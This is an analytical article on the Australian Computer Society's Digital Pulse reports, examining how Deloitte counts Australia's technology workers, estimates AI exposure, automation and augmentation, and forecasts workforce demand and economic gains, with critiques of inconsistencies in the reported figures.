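# The Australian Computer Society's Digital Pulse reports on AI and jobs

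## What Digital Pulse is and what it measures

ACS Australia's Digital Pulse is a yearly report on Australia's technology workforce and digital economy. The Australian Computer Society (ACS), the professional association for technology workers, commissions and publishes it. Deloitte Access Economics, Deloitte Australia's economics consultancy, writes it. A typical edition counts the country's technology workers, forecasts how many more of them employers will need, and makes recommendations to government, business and educators. Editions since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 also estimate how AI will change people's work.

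ACS dates from 1966, and its members work in business, government and education. ACS (2024) put their number at more than 49,500. *AI opportunity at risk without skilled tech workforce* (ACS, 2026), the press release for the latest edition, puts it at over 42,000. ACS is a registered charity, but it also takes part in the system that Digital Pulse describes. It accredits universities, assesses the skills of technology professionals who want to migrate to Australia, offers training and certifies practitioners.

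ACS has a stake in the findings, because if Australia needs more technology workers, training or certification, it needs more of what ACS does. In the 2026 release, ACS called for mandatory skills certification in AI, cyber security and critical infrastructure roles. Deloitte does the modelling, and ACS's stake doesn't make the numbers wrong, but it is a reason to check how a figure was produced before repeating it.

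The editions show fairly clearly how ACS and Deloitte divide the work. ACS's president and chief executive sign the forewords, and ACS sends the workforce surveys to its members. Deloitte's economists run the surveys, buy in data, build the forecasts and write the chapters. Deloitte adds a notice that it prepared the work solely for ACS and owes no duty of care to anyone else. Such notices are standard in consultancy reports, but this one seems odd in a document that ACS addresses to the whole country. On outside checking, the method appendix to the 2023 edition, ACS (2023), mentions that the team "stress-tested" its approach with experts in skills, technology and labour-market modelling. The same bullet point ends with "this work requires QA" (quality assurance), apparently a drafting note left in by mistake.

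### Twelve editions

Deloitte numbers the 2023 edition as the ninth, which puts the first in 2015 if none was skipped. However, two ACS web pages, an article for the society's sixtieth anniversary (ACS, 2026) and a guide for technology workers to the latest edition (ACS, 2026), date the series from 2014.

The older documents show that the first edition came out in 2015. On 16 June 2015, ACS (2015) announced Digital Pulse as "a new report" that succeeded a yearly collection of figures, the ICT (information and communications technology) Statistical Compendium. The following April, ACS (2016) described the 2016 report as the second edition, and ACS called the 2018 report the fourth annual stocktake. The most likely reason for the mistake is that the headline count of workers in the first edition, ACS's *Australia's Digital Pulse* (2015), is for 2014, and Deloitte has since measured the workforce's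 growth from that base.

The early reports had little to do with AI. The first covered digital skills, jobs and computing in schools, and warned that Australia would need 100,000 more technology workers by 2020 while the number of graduates was falling. Later editions kept the yearly count and added workforce diversity in 2016, government policy in 2017 and international competitiveness in 2018. ACS (2019) covered the economics of reskilling, and ACS (2020) covered the COVID-19 crisis. ACS was therefore warning of a shortage of technology workers years before generative AI, and the editions since ChatGPT have fitted AI into that argument.

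Those four editions have the following themes:

- **2023, "A new approach to building technology skills":** AI and other critical technologies will alter tasks in nearly every occupation, so employers and educators should plan around skills instead of job titles.
- **2024, "A decade of digital leadership":** Australia needs new sources of technology workers, a more diverse workforce, more interest from schoolchildren and faster adoption of AI by business.
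- **2025, "Today, meet tomorrow":** Many workers and executives lack digital skills that their jobs require, above all in AI and cyber security.
- **2026, "Now Shapes Next":** Australia needs skilled and professionally recognised people to build, govern and secure AI systems, at a time when its technology workforce has slightly shrunk.

### Who counts as a technology worker

Australia has no official statistic for "the tech workforce". The Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) publishes figures for the information, media and telecommunications industry, but as ACS explained in the first edition, these leave out software developers who work in banks and include people who publish printed newspapers.

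Deloitte instead uses a method that Ian Dennis, lead researcher at the Centre for Innovative Industries Economic Research, developed for ACS's earlier compendiums of 2008 to 2013. It combines two official classifications, one of occupations and one of industries. A person counts as a technology worker by meeting either of two conditions:

1. The person has one of a list of technology occupations, in any industry.
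2. The person has any job at all in one of three technology industries: telecommunications services; internet service providers, search portals and data processing; or computer system design.

ACS published the full list of occupations in the 2024 edition, with a count for 2023.

| Group | Examples | Where they count | Workers, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICT management and operations | ICT managers, security specialists, management and organisation analysts | Any industry | 331,125 |
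| ICT technical and professional | Programmers, web designers, network professionals | Any industry | 359,139 |
| ICT sales | Sales professionals, sales assistants | Any industry | 40,790 |
| ICT trades | Support technicians, telecommunications trades workers | Any industry | 94,727 |
| Electronic trades and professional | Electronics technicians and draftspersons | Technology industries only | 3,095 |
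| Administration and logistics support | Everyone else | Technology industries only | 139,187 |
| **Total** | | | **968,063** |

Of that total, 539,705 people, or 56%, worked outside the three technology industries, up from 52% in 2014. Financial and insurance firms employed almost 87,000 of them, and public administration and safety almost 83,000. Counting across the whole economy makes sense because a programmer who maintains a bank's payment system does much the same work as one at a software company, but a count of technology companies would exclude the bank's programmer.

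The definition also covers jobs that are not technical. A receptionist counts as a technology worker if she works at a telecommunications company but not if she works at a law firm. Nearly a third of the people in the three technology industries are in the administration and logistics group. The occupation list also includes management and organisation analysts in any industry. The "management and operations" group is larger in the rest of professional services (73,275) than in computer system design (63,537), so the total probably includes many consultants whose jobs are not especially technical.

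Keeping one definition since 2008 allows comparison over time. But the headline figure includes people who do technology work and people who do other work for technology companies, so it is much larger than the number who could build or repair a computer system. AI may affect a technology company's receptionist and its programmers quite differently.

### Where the numbers come from

Digital Pulse's most reliable data are official statistics. The ABS supplies employment by occupation and industry, partly through a customised data request, and the census adds hours worked and fields of study. Other government sources cover visas, university degrees and vocational training. For its 2023 estimate of AI's effects, Deloitte also used the Australian Skills Classification, a government list that breaks about 230 occupations into 284 skill clusters, or groups of similar tasks.

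Job advertisements show what employers ask for. Deloitte gets them from Lightcast, a labour-market data company, and the 2023 edition uses 265,000 advertisements for technology workers dating back to 2012. Over the ten years to 2022, the share listing skills in AI, machine learning or language processing rose from 0.2% to 4.0%. Advertisements are a quick way to spot such trends, but what employers ask for can differ from what the person they hire ends up doing. Deloitte acknowledges that advertisements also can't capture skills that don't exist yet.

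The International Data Corporation (IDC), a market research company, forecast Australian spending on each technology to 2030. Deloitte converted these forecasts into demand for skills by assuming a constant ratio between investment and job advertisements. That ratio had been stable for eight years for cloud computing but only two for AI. ACS described the AI projection as the most uncertain of the set.

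Deloitte's own surveys are the weakest source for national totals, but they cover things that official data miss, such as whether people feel their employer uses their skills. In May and June 2023, Deloitte surveyed 805 technology workers, technology students, and people with a technology qualification who worked in other fields. Respondents came from ACS's mailing lists and social media and from a commercial panel. Digital Pulse describes the survey as "not representative of the population". Women, for example, made up 47% of respondents but 29% of the technology workforce.

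Despite the warning, Deloitte scaled up some of the answers in the same edition. It applied the share of surveyed migrants who reported underused skills to future arrivals and estimated that employers could make better use of 48,000 migrants, which would be worth about $186 million.

Later surveys were larger. The 2024 survey had 1,887 respondents, 97% of them from the commercial panel, so ACS members could have had little effect on the results. For the 2025 edition (ACS, 2025), Deloitte surveyed more than 1,200 workers and more than 300 senior executives. It used the executives' answers to estimate that around 150,000 businesses had significant or severe gaps in digital skills. This estimate deserves less trust than the employment counts that appear alongside it because it extrapolates from so few executives.

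### Exposure, automation, augmentation and displacement

People often confuse four terms that recur in arguments about AI and jobs. To illustrate them, suppose a call-centre worker spends 10 hours of a 40-hour week answering routine questions, 10 writing notes after calls and 20 resolving complaints. Suppose also that AI can do or help with the first two tasks but not the third.

*Exposure* is the share of a job's tasks or working time that a technology could affect, whether by helping the worker or by doing the work instead. Here it is 20 hours out of 40, or 50%. *Automation* means the technology does a task in place of the worker, as when a chatbot answers the routine questions. *Augmentation* means the technology helps and the worker still does the task, as when software drafts the notes and she corrects them. *Displacement* is the loss of jobs because a technology does the work.

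Exposure alone doesn't determine how many jobs are lost. Suppose the call centre employs 100 such workers, a chatbot takes over all the routine questions, and drafting software halves the time spent on notes. Each worker's 40 hours of work shrink to 25. If the number of calls stays the same, 63 people can do the work of 100, and the company could either cut 37 jobs or keep everyone and spend the spare hours on complaints it used to handle badly. If better service brings in 60% more calls, the company still needs all 100 workers. Exposure is 50% in every case, but displacement ranges from zero to 37% of jobs.

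The example also shows that augmentation does not guarantee that jobs are safe. A third of the saved hours came from the drafting software, which did not replace anyone at any task.

In the 2023 edition, ACS also distinguished between changed and automated tasks. Its example of a changed task was translating code between programming languages, which AI makes easier, and its example of automation was chatbots, which had already replaced some call-support roles. But the calculation counts a task as affected whether the technology would augment or replace it. The edition's best-known figures, 95% of workers significantly affected by critical technologies and 86% of occupations with skills that AI will affect, therefore measure exposure and are not forecasts of job losses.

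ACS has been more careful in some places than in others to distinguish what AI could do from what it is already doing. In its 2026 guide for technology workers, ACS wrote that about 70% of their time goes on tasks that AI "can influence or support", and stressed that this does not mean AI is replacing 70% of jobs. In the press release for the same edition, ACS made the much stronger claim that AI now affects 70% of these workers' tasks.

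Australian evidence so far is consistent with a loose link between exposure to AI and employment. The federal Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) monitors the two together, and its 2026 study, *AI and employment in Australia*, starts from the position that AI could reduce or increase employment. The summary page, *The AI and employment in Australia report*, lists no evidence of broad upheaval in the labour market. However, occupations more exposed to automation by generative AI have grown more slowly than others. DEWR interprets this as an early sign of modest slowing in some highly exposed occupations, not proof of large job losses.

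## The 2023 estimate of how much work AI would affect

The best-known numbers in the 2023 edition come from one calculation, which Deloitte ran for eight critical technologies separately and together. Deloitte estimated that the eight combined would affect at least a fifth of the working time of 95% of Australian workers, and that AI alone would do so for about half. It is therefore wrong to quote the 95% as a finding about AI, and the AI figure also needs care because it depends on how Deloitte decided what counts as "affected".

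### How Deloitte made the estimate

In the method appendix, ACS sets out four steps:

1. Deloitte chose technologies from the federal government's List of Critical Technologies in the National Interest. Eight went into this estimate: AI, cloud computing, advanced data analytics, cyber security, the Internet of Things (networked sensors and devices), virtual worlds, robotics and sensors, and additive manufacturing (3D printing).
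2. For each technology, Deloitte judged which of the 284 skill clusters it would affect. AI affects "verifying accuracy of data or documents", for example.
3. For each occupation, Deloitte added up the share of working time that people spend on the affected clusters.
4. Deloitte weighted the occupations by hours worked, taken from the census, to get a share for the whole economy.

ACS did not print a formula, but the steps amount to this (a reconstruction from the appendix):

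*Exposure of an occupation* = sum over all clusters of (share of work time spent on the cluster × *a*)

*Share of all hours affected* = sum over all occupations of (hours worked × exposure) ÷ total hours worked

Here *a* is 1 if the technology affects the cluster and 0 if it doesn't. For the combined figures, *a* is 1 if at least one of the eight technologies affects the cluster.

The claim that *a* can only be 0 or 1 is an inference. ACS gives the number of clusters that each technology affects, but not how strongly it affects them. Ten occupations also score 100% on the combined measure, which would be hard to reach if a cluster could count as partly affected.

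All-or-nothing scoring matters because the clusters are broad. "Provide customer service and communicate information" includes both reading out opening hours and calming an angry customer. If AI can help with some of that work, all the time spent on the cluster counts as affected, which can overstate the total. The scoring can also understate it, because a cluster that Deloitte judged unaffected counts for nothing even if AI could help with a small part of it. The appendix doesn't show how large either error is.

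### Eight technologies together and AI alone

| Technology | Clusters affected | Occupations with any affected skill | Occupations with at least 20% of time affected | Share of all work hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 61 | 86% | 52% | 25% |
| Advanced data analytics | 60 | 94% | 46% | 28% |
| Cloud computing | 54 | 95% | 46% | 25% |
| Cyber security | 29 | 84% | 33% | 18% |
| Robotics and sensors | 60 | 72% | 38% | 17% |
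| Virtual worlds | 50 | 92% | 35% | 15% |
| Internet of Things | 36 | 66% | 14% | 8% |
| Additive manufacturing | 18 | 34% | 11% | 3% |
| **Any of the eight** | **219** | not given | **95% of workers** | **74%** |

At 2022 employment levels, 95% of workers was 11.2 million people. The 74% of hours was 280 million, evidently per week, since total hours would then average about 32 per worker. ACS estimated that AI alone would significantly affect almost 6 million people.

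AI stands out from the other technologies less than the publicity suggests. Data analytics affects more hours, and cloud computing affects the same share as AI. In 2022, 59% of Australian businesses already used cloud computing and 63% used cyber security technology, so the 95% figure partly describes technology that most businesses already had. Treating the combined results as results for AI alone nearly doubles the number of people affected and triples the number of hours.

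The AI row covers more than generative AI. Deloitte's category includes AI, machine learning and natural language processing, so it takes in a bank's fraud-detection model and a phone menu that recognises speech as well as ChatGPT. This is easy to miss because ACS opened the edition with generative AI.

The 86% figure, which ACS and others later repeated, uses the lowest threshold. An occupation counts if AI affects any of its skills, however little time people spend on them. Only about a fifth of the clusters are on the AI list, but they include "gather or analyse information" and "distribute, write, edit or compile documents", which are part of almost any office job.

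### How the 20% threshold works

In an invented occupation, permit officer, 10,000 people each work 40 hours a week. Each officer spends 10 hours checking documents and updating a database, which AI can affect, and 30 hours inspecting building sites, which it can't. The occupation's exposure is therefore 25%. Because that is above 20%, all 10,000 officers count as significantly affected, although three-quarters of their work stays the same.

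If AI cuts the time spent on paperwork by a fifth, each officer saves two hours a week, or 5% of the job, but the count still includes all 10,000 officers. If the officers had spent 7 hours on paperwork instead of 10, their exposure would have been 17.5% and the count would have included none of them.

Counting hours avoids this problem. The permit officers add 100,000 affected hours out of 400,000, which fairly describes their week. The 25% of hours is therefore the more informative result for AI, though less dramatic. It covers hours that AI could affect in some way, not hours that it would save.

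The appendix gives no reason for the 20% threshold and no results for others. Average exposure to AI across the economy is 25%, so many occupations are probably close to the threshold, and different judgements on a few broad clusters could move large numbers of people above or below it.

### The most exposed jobs

AI would affect the largest share of working time among technology workers, including ICT support and test engineers (90%), ICT business and systems analysts (81%), graphic and web designers and illustrators (78%), software and applications programmers (74%), and computer network professionals (73%). Outside the technology workforce, the shares are highest for journalists and other writers (70%), librarians (68%), visual arts and crafts professionals (66%), and insurance agents and public relations professionals (both 63%).

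This ranking is plausible, since most of these people work with text, code or images all day. A later survey weakly supports it. According to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *AI has low impact on job vacancies in August* (2026), 16% of businesses in information media and telecommunications reported that AI had reduced their vacancies, the highest share of any industry. But across all industries only 4% reported a reduction and about 82% reported no effect, so an economy can have a quarter of its hours exposed to AI while few employers change how many people they are looking for.

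The combined ranking is much stranger, with psychiatrists scoring 100%, the same as telemarketers, bank workers and bookkeepers. Much of the psychiatrists' score comes from virtual worlds, which would affect 68% of their time. Cyber security would affect 89% of telemarketers' working time, but only 61% of working time in the occupation group that includes ICT security specialists.

In the estimate, cyber security matters more to a telemarketer's work than to a security specialist's, probably because Deloitte counted "collect information from people" as a cluster that cyber security affects, and telemarketers do that all day. If so, "affected" may mean little more than that somebody has to keep the data safe. That is very different from a technology changing someone's job, and it is a good reason not to rely on the 95% figure at all.

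### The estimate against its own limits

Deloitte acknowledged the method's weaknesses. In the appendix, ACS lists three relevant ones: the method does not distinguish between augmenting a task and replacing it, it has no time frame, and it "cannot identify the extent of the reskilling need". ACS ignored some of these weaknesses at the front of the document.

The clearest case is reskilling. In the executive summary, ACS wrote that 95% of the workforce "require some reskilling". This is compatible with the caveat if "some" doesn't specify an extent, but then the claim is nearly uninformative, because it would cover a worker who spends ten minutes learning to use a new button. Even then, it may not be true. Elsewhere in the edition, ACS wrote that for some people AI "will simply be a tool that operates inside an app", possibly without their knowledge. The count includes those people, and it's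 hard to see what they would need to relearn.

ACS also dated the results to 2030, although the calculation itself has no date in it. Deloitte assumed that the effects would arrive by then because businesses expected to have adopted the technologies. But according to the expectations ACS published in the same edition, 63% of businesses expected to use AI by 2030, 23% virtual worlds and only 15% advanced robotics. Reaching 74% of hours would in effect require every business to use all eight technologies. Large firms tend to adopt technology sooner and employ more people, so 15% of businesses could employ much more than 15% of workers, but not all of them.

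The estimate's main limitation is that it doesn't separate work AI would automate from work it would augment. The 74% figure for programmers is equally consistent with software companies hiring more programmers and with them hiring hardly any. ACS acknowledged that other studies, including work by the New South Wales Productivity Commission and Goldman Sachs, had made this distinction, so Deloitte knew it could be done.

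The report doesn't make clear who judged the clusters. Deloitte attributes the step to "academic research", and the source lines under the charts name "Fenton et al (2022)", but no such work appears in the reference list. The name could be a slip for Felten and colleagues, whose measure of exposure to AI was then the most common one internationally. But their measure links AI applications to 52 human abilities, not to skill clusters, and doesn't cover cloud computing or 3D printing, so it could not have supplied the whole estimate without a lot of extra work. ACS also named only ten of the 61 clusters on the AI list. The estimate can't be reproduced as published, because the judgements behind every result are missing.

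The leftover note that the work "requires QA" is on the appendix page that introduces this analysis, beside a mention of two further opportunities for external verification. Someone may still have checked the numbers, since an outdated note can easily be left in by mistake. There are also some small errors that barely matter. The number of clusters is 284 in some places and 285 in others, and the number of occupations is 229 or 230. Cloud computing affects 80% of bank workers' time in the text and 83% in the chart beside it. A bigger discrepancy is that the main chapter describes an analysis of 2,136 tasks, while the appendix and all the results refer to clusters. Judging 2,136 narrow tasks would have given a much finer estimate.

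### A later study that separates automation from augmentation

Jobs and Skills Australia, a federal agency that studies workforce and training needs, published a better-documented estimate in 2025. Its report, *Our Gen AI Transition*, covers only generative AI and gives every occupation separate scores for automation and augmentation.

In its technical notes, Jobs and Skills Australia says it adapted a method from the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work. For each task listed under an occupation in the official classification, Jobs and Skills Australia asked GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to score the potential to automate the task and the potential to augment it, each between 0 and 1. Each of an occupation's two scores is the unweighted average across its tasks.

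Child care centre managers, for example, have eight tasks. Keeping records and accounts scored 0.7 for automation, while the other seven, such as liaising with parents and supervising carers, scored 0.2 or 0.3. The agency classes scores below 0.5 as low and scores of 0.7 or above as high, so the job's average of 0.31 for automation is low and its average of 0.65 for augmentation is medium.

On this measure, 4% of the workforce was in occupations with high exposure to automation, 17% in those with medium exposure and 79% in those with low exposure. For augmentation, the shares were 31% high, 56% medium and 13% low. Nearly half of workers were in jobs with low exposure to automation and medium exposure to augmentation, where the agency expected change more than disruption.

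These results don't contradict Deloitte's. If anything, they suggest that AI could affect more workers, with 87% in occupations that have at least medium potential for augmentation, against about half above Deloitte's threshold for AI. The comparison is only rough, because a score of 0.65 doesn't mean 65% of a worker's time. The agency's scores also separate occupations that Deloitte rated almost the same. In the 2023 edition, telemarketers, filing clerks, bank workers and management analysts all scored between 97% and 100% for the eight technologies together, while the agency's automation scores for them are 0.81, 0.76, 0.54 and 0.53.

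The split also shows that women face the greater risk. About 7% of women worked in occupations with high automation exposure, compared with 1% of men, largely because women hold so many clerical jobs. In *Generative AI to augment and advance the way we work in Australia*, Jobs and Skills Australia's announcement of the study, Commissioner Barney Glover named administrative and clerical roles as those where AI could displace people. Deloitte's AI ranking instead has engineers and analysts at the top.

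The agency's study relies on GPT-4's ratings of what language models can do, which the agency acknowledged are probably optimistic. As a check, it compared the automation scores with workers' views on a website about robots taking jobs and found a correlation of only 0.25. The task descriptions date from 2013. The study also gives every task equal weight, so a surgeon's operations count no more than the paperwork. The agency tested weights based on working time, using the same Australian Skills Classification that Deloitte had used, but the results hardly changed. It kept the plain averages because it thought the time data were less accurate than they appeared.

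The wording of the prompts is a less obvious weakness. The agency asked GPT-4 to score augmentation as a gain in productivity or quality "without reducing the amount of labour required", which excludes by definition any augmentation that reduces the need for labour. If AI halves the time a worker needs for a task that she still does herself, neither score clearly captures it, yet this is how augmentation can lead to job losses. The two prompts also differ in other ways, so 0.65 on one scale may not be more than 0.31 on the other. Augmentation probably did outweigh automation with the technology of the time, but the size of the gap deserves little weight. The 4% is not an upper limit, because the agency itself expected exposure to change as AI improved, particularly with agents that carry out work on their own.

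Despite these faults, other researchers can use the separate scores for augmentation and automation in ways that Deloitte's single figure would not allow. *Generative AI and Occupational Change in Australia* (Lennox and Dixon, 2026) uses them in a model of the economy in which augmentation and automation compete to do each task. DEWR based its labour market monitoring on the agency's study and found slower growth in the occupations more exposed to automation. An estimate that combined the two effects could easily have hidden that pattern.

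### The 70% figure in the 2026 edition

ACS has worded the 2026 figure of 70% for technology workers inconsistently. The ACS guide refers to tasks that AI "can influence or support", which describes a potential effect, while the ACS press release and ACS's career article *How to keep your technology skills current* describe something that has already happened. The press release also refers to a share of tasks, while the guide and the article refer to a share of time. These shares can differ because some tasks take longer than others.

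ACS doesn't explain in any of these places how Deloitte reached the number. Deloitte may have updated the 2023 method, which would fit the phrase "can influence or support", or it may have asked technology workers about their jobs. The career article mentions workers who report that AI augments tasks, automates parts of their work and creates new responsibilities, and the guide uses the same three categories to explain the 70%. This is weak evidence of a survey. Anyone who wants to rely on the figure can look for the method in the full edition, which is available free through a form on ACS's *For the human in the loop* (2026) web page.

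The 70% can't be used to measure change since 2023 until the method behind it is clear. The nearest figure in the earlier edition is that critical technologies would affect 92% of technology workers' time, but that covers eight technologies, so it isn't comparable with the 70%. Neither is the 25% of hours that edition gave for AI, which covers the whole Australian workforce. For technology workers, ACS gave no AI-only average in 2023, only scores for individual occupations, and the five highest ranged from 73% to 90%. An average of 70% three years later could reflect wider use of AI, a different way of counting, or no change at all.

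## Forecasts of economic gains, job losses and demand for technology workers

ACS has mostly quoted other organisations on how many jobs AI will remove or create. Deloitte's own forecasts are narrower. They estimate how many technology workers Australia will need, and Deloitte has cut them sharply since 2023.

### Job losses

The main displacement figures in the 2023 edition come from the New South Wales Productivity Commission, a state government adviser. According to ACS, emerging technologies may eliminate 7% of existing jobs by 2035, but new jobs that the technologies create will add 4%, and growth in existing jobs will add 19%. ACS treats the net gain of 16% as evidence that technology creates more jobs than it destroys.

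The figures don't support that conclusion. ACS attributes only the 7% loss and the 4% gain to the technologies, and together they leave employment 3% lower. The net gain comes entirely from the 19% increase, and ACS doesn't explain what causes that increase. If the estimate starts from 2022, 19% is about 1.3% a year. According to ACS, the whole Australian workforce grew by about 2% a year over the decade to 2024, so ordinary economic growth could account for the entire 19%. Technology may contribute something, since cheaper services can raise demand, but there is no way to tell how much.

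The reference is also inconsistent. The text names the state commission twice, but the footnote cites *Advancing Prosperity*, a 2023 report by the separate national Productivity Commission. The footnote is probably the mistake, in which case it points to the wrong report for the assumptions behind the 7%.

ACS also cites a claim by the investment bank Goldman Sachs that AI could automate 300 million jobs worldwide, but doesn't give a date or say what share of those jobs are in Australia.

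### What the dollar figures measure

The editions contain several large sums that readers could mistake for gains from AI. Only two of them are.

| Figure | Edition | Who estimated it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| $16 billion | 2023 | Deloitte | Output lost in 2030 because of a shortage of technology workers |
| Nearly $600 billion | 2023 | Deloitte | Present size of the industries that generative AI will disrupt soonest |
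| $115 billion a year by 2030 | 2024 | Tech Council of Australia | Gain from generative AI |
| $25 billion by 2035 | 2025 | Deloitte | Gain if all businesses cut their digital skills gaps to the level of the best |
| $116 billion over a decade | 2026 | Productivity Commission | Gain from AI adoption |
| $476 billion in 2025 | 2026 | Deloitte | Contribution of digital skills of every kind |

The two AI estimates are almost the same amount but cover different periods. In the 2024 edition, ACS wrote that generative AI "would contribute $115 billion each year" by 2030. The footnote links to a web page of the Tech Council, an industry body, but the title of that page uses "could" instead of "would". In 2026, ACS cited the national Productivity Commission for the $116 billion "over the next decade".

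That phrase could mean that the $116 billion is a running total, which would average $11.6 billion a year, a tenth of the Tech Council's figure. It more likely means that yearly output will be $116 billion higher after ten years, since economists usually express a productivity gain as a higher level of output. Both gains would then be worth about 4% of the present economy and differ mainly in timing. The Tech Council's would arrive by 2030 and come from generative AI alone, while the Commission's would take until the mid-2030s and include other AI. The Commission's estimate is more cautious on either reading.

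Deloitte estimates that Australia would lose $16 billion in 2030 if it were short of 237,000 technology workers, counting the higher wages those people would have earned and the returns to business owners. The figure has little to do with AI's benefits. It comes to about $67,500 per missing worker. ACS says technology workers earn $11,336 a year more than professional services workers, which would explain only $2.7 billion of the total. The rest presumably comes from lost returns to owners, or from a comparison with lower-paid jobs, but ACS doesn't give the breakdown.

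Deloitte started with 928,000 technology workers in 2022, subtracted 102,000 retirements, and added 161,000 migrants and 148,000 people from education, which left the workforce about 237,000 short of its 2030 target of 1,371,000. That shortage leaves out the net 133,000 people Deloitte expected to move in from other occupations. Including them reduces the gap to 104,000, of whom 32,000 are needed only if Australia matches American spending on critical technologies as a share of the economy.

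The gap under business as usual is therefore 72,000 workers. ACS correctly describes the 237,000 as people Australia needs to "skill" in one chapter, but calls them a labour shortage in the next. If the cost is proportional to the number of missing workers, a shortage of 72,000 would cost about $5 billion.

The $476 billion figure covers the use of digital skills across the workforce, most of which has nothing to do with AI. For the 2025 edition, Deloitte estimated that Australians spend 39% of their working time using digital skills, and ACS counts the use of spreadsheets and online collaboration tools among them. Such a total would include work that people have done on computers for decades. Measuring the gain from AI would require comparing output with and without it, which the $476 billion estimate does not do.

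### The forecast of AI specialists

In the 2023 edition, Deloitte forecast that the number of AI specialists would grow from 14,500 in 2022 to 129,000 in 2030, or about 31% a year. These are technology workers with skills in AI, machine learning or language processing. Another 76,000 people outside the technology workforce would have such skills.

Deloitte derived the forecast from IDC's figures for AI spending, which rise from less than $5 billion in 2022 to over $27 billion in 2030, and from its assumption that job advertisements keep pace with investment. In outline (a reconstruction from the appendix):

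*AI advertisements in 2030* = AI spending in 2030 × (AI advertisements now ÷ AI spending now)

The forecast depends on how many specialists each dollar of AI spending supports. If a dollar supports half as many in 2030 as it did in 2022, Australia will have about 64,500 AI specialists instead of 129,000. This could easily happen, because a business can spend its AI budget on computing power or subscriptions to finished products without hiring anyone to build a model. ACS acknowledged that the AI workforce would be "more modest" if most people could use the technology inside ordinary software.

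In ACS's forecasts, spending on AI grows between five and seven times, depending on the passage, while the number of specialists grows nine times. ACS doesn't explain the difference.

Job advertisements give some early evidence on the assumption. According to ACS, the number listing core AI skills rose from 300 in 2013 to almost 6,000 in 2023, though that was below the 2021 peak. Between 2019 and 2023, advertisements for data scientists with AI skills fell by two-thirds, while those for cyber security analysts and product managers with AI skills more than tripled. Employers were looking less for people to develop AI and more for people to apply it. These figures do not disprove the forecast, and advertisements could have surged since. But the shift is towards jobs in which AI is one of several skills, and a count of "AI specialists" describes those jobs poorly.

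### A skills gap larger than the workforce

Alongside the 129,000 specialists, ACS reported a "skills gap" of 496,000. The gap counts each worker's skills separately, so a specialist who can program, analyse data, solve problems and work in a team counts four times. Deloitte estimated that the AI workforce would need 558,192 skills in 2030, up from 62,515 in 2022, with about 4.3 skills per worker in both years.

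In the 2024 edition, ACS restated the gap as 496,000 "people with a range of technical and people skills". That is impossible, because the same passage puts the total need for AI-skilled people at 129,000. ACS made the same mistake with two other technologies.

| Technology | Workers, 2022 | Workers needed, 2030 | Extra workers | "People" missing, 2024 edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 14,500 | 129,000 | 114,500 | 496,000 |
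| Advanced data analytics | 48,000 | 134,000 | 86,000 | 290,000 |
| Cyber security | 24,700 | 48,000 | 23,300 | 78,000 |

The error inflates the shortage of AI workers more than fourfold. It was probably a slip in summarising, since a page earlier ACS correctly described the cyber security gap as almost 80,000 "individual soft and technical skills".

The 496,000 figure is a poor measure of how much training Australia needs, even as a count of skills. About 30% of those skills are teamwork, communication, problem solving, research and planning. A programmer who moves into AI from another technology job already has those skills, and probably several technical ones, but they still count towards the gap because Deloitte compared the future AI workforce only with the existing AI workforce.

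### Falling forecasts for the technology workforce

The forecasts for the whole technology workforce are easier to check, because each edition adds a new count.

| Edition | Latest count | Forecast | Growth per year | Extra workers per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 928,000 (2022) | 1.34 million by 2030 | 4.7% | 51,000 |
| 2024 | 968,063 (2023) | 1.32 million by 2030 | 4.6% | 51,000 |
| 2025 | 982,328 (2024) | 1.24 million by 2030 | 4.0% | 43,000 |
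| 2025 | 982,328 (2024) | 1.48 million by 2035 | 3.8% | 45,000 |
| 2026 | 967,000 (2025) | 1.23 million by 2035 | 2.4% | 26,000 |

The growth rates and yearly increases were calculated from the published counts and forecasts. The 2023 row leaves out the 32,000 workers needed to match American spending.

The biggest change is in the last two rows. Deloitte's forecast for the number of technology workers in Australia in 2035 fell by about 250,000 between the 2025 and 2026 editions. The new forecast for 2035 is slightly lower than the 2025 edition's forecast for 2030.

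In 2025, ACS forecast that Australia would need about 230,000 more technology workers by 2030. Its 2026 forecast was 259,000 more by 2035. The headline figure rose, but because the deadline moved back five years, the number needed each year fell by more than 40%. The 2026 press release doesn't mention the earlier forecast.

The forecast for New South Wales shows a similar drop. The 2025 edition forecast 467,768 technology workers in the state by 2030. ACS's *NSW needs 75,500 more tech professionals by 2035* (2026) forecasts growth from 352,800 to 428,300 by 2035.

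Describing these numbers as a "need" is questionable, because the ACS release for New South Wales presents the same increase both as what the state will need and as what Deloitte forecasts it will get. An employment forecast can show a shortage only if it is compared with the likely supply of workers, a comparison Deloitte made in 2023.

### The million workers nobody counted

In the 2024 edition, ACS announced that the technology workforce would pass 1 million by the end of August 2024. The exact forecast was 1,011,584, and the latest actual count at the time was 968,063, for 2023. The workforce then grew more slowly than Deloitte had expected.

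ACS published a count of 982,328 technology workers for 2024 in the tables at the back of the 2025 edition. At the front, it wrote that the sector employed "more than 1 million technology workers", which matches Deloitte's forecast for 2025. The 2025 count, published later, was 967,000. No count in these editions has reached a million. ACS used the same list of occupations in 2024 and 2025, so a change of definition does not explain the shortfall.

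### The fall in 2025

According to ACS, the technology workforce shrank by 0.3% in 2025, the first fall on record. This loss of about 3,000 people implies a 2024 workforce of about 970,000, but the 2025 edition put it at 982,328. The fall from that figure would be 1.6%.

The most likely explanation is that the ABS or Deloitte revised the 2024 data, though a change of method is possible. Either way, the apparent revision of 12,000 people is about four times the fall itself, so the data are too imprecise to establish that the workforce "shrank for the first time". They better support the finding that the workforce stopped growing, because the 2025 count is almost identical to the 2023 count, after a decade of about 5% annual growth.

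The mix of jobs changed more than the total. ACS's news site, Information Age, reported that worker numbers fell in ICT sales, in ICT trades such as support technicians, and in administration and logistics, but grew in technical, professional and management roles.

A comparison of the tables in the 2024 and 2025 editions shows that the same three groups had already lost about 13,000 workers between 2023 and 2024. Sales jobs fell by 8%, administration and logistics jobs by 5% and trades jobs by 2%. The total rose that year only because technical and professional jobs grew by nearly 28,000.

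### Whether AI caused it

AI plausibly caused part of the change. Information Age pointed out that government research had rated sales and administration jobs among the most vulnerable to automation by generative AI. Telstra, Atlassian, WiseTech and Afterpay had also made layoffs in which AI was cited as a factor. Such explanations are weak evidence, since a company cutting costs may prefer to talk about AI rather than falling sales or earlier overhiring.

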